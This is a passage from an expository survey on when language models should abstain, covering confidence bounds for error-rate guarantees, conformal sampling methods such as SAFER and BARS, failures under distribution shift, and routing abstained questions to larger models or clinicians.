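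The choice of bound matters most when the limit is strict. To establish an error rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence at one cut-off, the exact Clopper–Pearson bound requires 59 answered questions with no errors, whereas the Hoeffding bound requires 600. Trying several cut-offs gives more chances for a bound to fail, so the proof divides δ by the number of cut-offs. With 20 cut-offs, the Clopper–Pearson bound requires 117 error-free answers instead of 59.

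Dong and Shinnou tested the method on seven models, using semantic entropy from ten samples. They randomly split the questions in half 100 times, each time choosing a cut-off on one half and testing it on the other. The table gives five of the models' results on TriviaQA with the Clopper–Pearson bound. The averages cover only the splits that produced a cut-off.

| Model | Wrong when it always answers | 5% limit: answered / wrong | Splits with no cut-off (5% limit) | 10% limit: answered / wrong |
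|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.3% | 23.8% / 3.8% | 34 | 51.7% / 8.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.5% | 39.0% / 3.7% | 4 | 83.3% / 9.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.8% | 62.1% / 4.0% | 0 | 99.9% / 8.8% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 11.5% | 71.6% / 4.2% | 0 | 93.7% / 9.0% |
| Vicuna-7B | 16.9% | 29.9% / 5.7% | 99 | 56.7% / 8.6% |

The method worked as intended for most models, but halving the limit from 10% to 5% reduced the share of questions Qwen2.5-7B answered from 83% to 39%.

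The Vicuna-7B result shows a gap in the theorem's guarantee. Only one of the 100 splits produced a cut-off at the 5% limit, and its error rate was 5.7%. The theorem allows this because finding no qualifying cut-off also counts as a success. When nearly every set of marked questions yields no cut-off, the rare set that yields one may well have made the model look better than it is. A cut-off found only after several attempts with fresh questions is therefore suspect.

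The experiments also depart from the theorem, which requires a list of cut-offs chosen in advance, with δ divided among them. The researchers instead tried every observed score with the full δ. They justify this as fixed-sequence testing, which has to stop at the first cut-off that fails. But their published algorithm continues to the end and keeps the highest cut-off that passes. They also marked a TriviaQA answer as right if its sentence similarity to the reference was at least 0.6. Hoche and colleagues found that sentence similarity can miss a wrong key fact, so the true error rates may be well above those in the table.

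### Guaranteeing a good answer somewhere in the set

Some systems can show the user several answers, such as draft reports for a doctor to choose from. *Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method of the same name, in which the system keeps sampling until the set probably contains an acceptable response. If each sample had a known probability p of being acceptable, the system could draw log ε/log(1 − p) samples, rounded up, where ε is the tolerated chance of failure. With p = 0.3 and ε = 0.1, that is seven samples.

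In practice p is unknown and varies between questions, so the method uses three cut-offs. It discards a new response that is too similar to one already in the set or has too low a quality score, and it stops sampling when a confidence score for the whole set is high enough. The quality score is usually the response's length-normalised probability.

The researchers try many combinations of cut-offs on marked questions. If ε is 20% and there are 200 questions, a combination exactly at the limit would leave 40 sets without an acceptable response on average, and 28 or fewer only about 2% of the time. A combination with 28 failures is therefore probably within the limit. After correcting for the number of combinations tested, the researchers pick one that gives small sets and wastes few samples.

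The method guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ over the marked questions, that the set for a new question contains an acceptable response with probability at least 1 − ε. This guarantee doesn't apply to any single response in the set, so a system that returns only one can't rely on it. A separate step for long responses selects individual sentences and limits the chance that any of them is wrong. Quach and colleagues tested the method on chest X-ray reports, news summaries and TriviaQA, and the average failure rate never exceeded the limit.

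With sampling capped at 20 responses per question, some limits on the failure rate can't be met. If a model gives no acceptable response within 20 attempts on 12% of questions, no cut-offs can bring the failure rate below 12%. *SAFER* (Wang, Fan and Wang, 2025) makes this an explicit reason to abstain. For each number of samples up to M, the largest number that is practical, it computes a Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the share of questions with no acceptable answer among the samples. It then uses the smallest number whose bound is within the limit. If even M samples aren't enough, the system is not used at that limit. This decision applies to the whole system and is made before any user asks a question.

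After sampling, Wang and colleagues filter out unlikely answers. The sampling limit holds with high probability, but the filter's cut-off limits the loss of acceptable answers only on average. If the two limits are α and β, the chance of having no acceptable answer left is at most α + β − αβ, which is 9.75% when both are 5%. The measured rate was 8.4% with LLaMA-3.1-8B on TriviaQA. *MiRD* (2026) also gives an on-average bound for the sampling step, for a fixed M.

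*BARS* makes the decision for each question separately. It stops early if the leading answer is clearly ahead, and refuses if the remaining samples can't settle which answer is the model's most common. One of its tests for whether N more samples are enough is

(K − 1)e^(−NΔ²/2) ≤ p*

where K is the number of possible answers, Δ is the gap between the two most probable and p* is the tolerated error. For the bridge, with K = 3, Δ = 0.3 and p* = 0.05, this takes 82 samples.

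The version of *BARS* with proven bounds therefore can't be used with the 16 samples per question in its language-model experiments, so those experiments used a looser version without proven bounds. With Qwen2.5-7B, the looser version refused 18.8% of GSM8K questions and drew 22.3% fewer samples than a system that always draws eight. On the harder MATH problems, it refused about half and answered 82.5% of the rest correctly. As with CITE, even the proven bounds concern only which answer the model gives most often.

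### When the new questions are different

All the guarantees about correctness depend on new questions resembling the marked ones, and a change in difficulty is enough to break them. Suppose a cut-off accepts 80% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. If the model is right on 80% of the marked questions, the system answers 66% of them, and only 3% of its answers are wrong. If users then ask harder questions, which the model gets right 30% of the time, 23% of the system's answers are wrong, even though the score separates right answers from wrong ones as well as before and its AUROC hasn't changed.

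Terven and colleagues saw this kind of failure when they applied the calibration they had fitted on TriviaQA to NQ-Open, another set of general-knowledge questions. The system answered 10.7% of the questions, and 63.6% of those answers were wrong by exact matching. The trained judge did better, with 43.0% of its answers wrong, but still scored below a system that never answers. Strict marking explains part of this, since the judge's average score rose from −0.012 to −0.004 when the researchers corrected the marks they had reviewed by hand.

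A system's owner can notice some of these changes by watching the answer rate, without marking any answers. The rate falls from 66% to 31% in the example with harder questions, and it fell from 20% to 11% in Terven and colleagues' experiment. But it won't fall if the model is confidently wrong on the new questions, so the only reliable check is to mark a fresh sample of answers. Changing the model, temperature or clustering method also calls for a new calibration, as changing M does.

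Quach and colleagues add that their guarantee doesn't cover conversations, in which each prompt depends on the ones before it, and may not hold for a particular type of question. For example, a system with an error rate of 2% on nine-tenths of its questions and 32% on the rest meets a 5% limit overall, but someone who asks only the second kind of question still faces a 32% error rate.

### What to do instead of answering

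When a system abstains, it can pass the question to a more capable model. Wei and colleagues built a two-stage system for programming problems along these lines. Two smaller models each write five programs and revise them using a few public tests. The system then computes

score = 0.5 × (share of programs that pass the public tests) − 0.5 × (normalised entropy)

where normalised entropy is the semantic entropy of the passing programs divided by its maximum for that number of clusters. If the score is at least 0.3, the system returns a program from the largest cluster. Otherwise, a model with 485 billion parameters tries the problem.

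This rule is strict, because in effect at least six of the ten programs have to pass and all those that pass have to behave identically. If all ten pass but one behaves differently from the other nine, the normalised entropy is 0.47 (using cluster shares as probabilities) and the score is only 0.27.

The small models returned programs for 69.8% of the problems, and 92.1% of those programs passed the hidden tests. Overall, the system solved 86.1% of the problems, while the best method that used the large model throughout solved 87.7%. The system used 65% less computation than that method. When Wei and colleagues removed the public-test term and relied on agreement alone, only 74.4% of the programs returned at the first stage passed. Lowering the cut-off from 0.3 to 0.2 increased the share of problems answered by the small models to 81%, but reduced the share solved overall to 79.2%.

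In medicine, a system that abstains would naturally refer the question to a clinician. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) tested a signal that could trigger such referrals. They tested it only on multiple-choice exam questions, with no actual referrals, and used the model's probability for each option instead of repeated samples. A conformal method keeps every option whose probability is above a cut-off. The cut-off is chosen using questions with known answers so that the right option is kept at least 90% of the time on average. If the cut-off is 0.2 and the probabilities are 0.70, 0.22, 0.05 and 0.03, two options remain. A hospital could let the system answer when one option remains and refer the question when several do.

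Accuracy was lower when the sets were larger, so set size is a reasonable signal for abstaining. However, the 90% is an average over all questions, and the misses could be concentrated in the single-option sets, where the system would answer. Set size also responded weakly to missing information. When the researchers removed details essential to the diagnosis, the sets grew much less than when they left the question intact and added an option to abstain.
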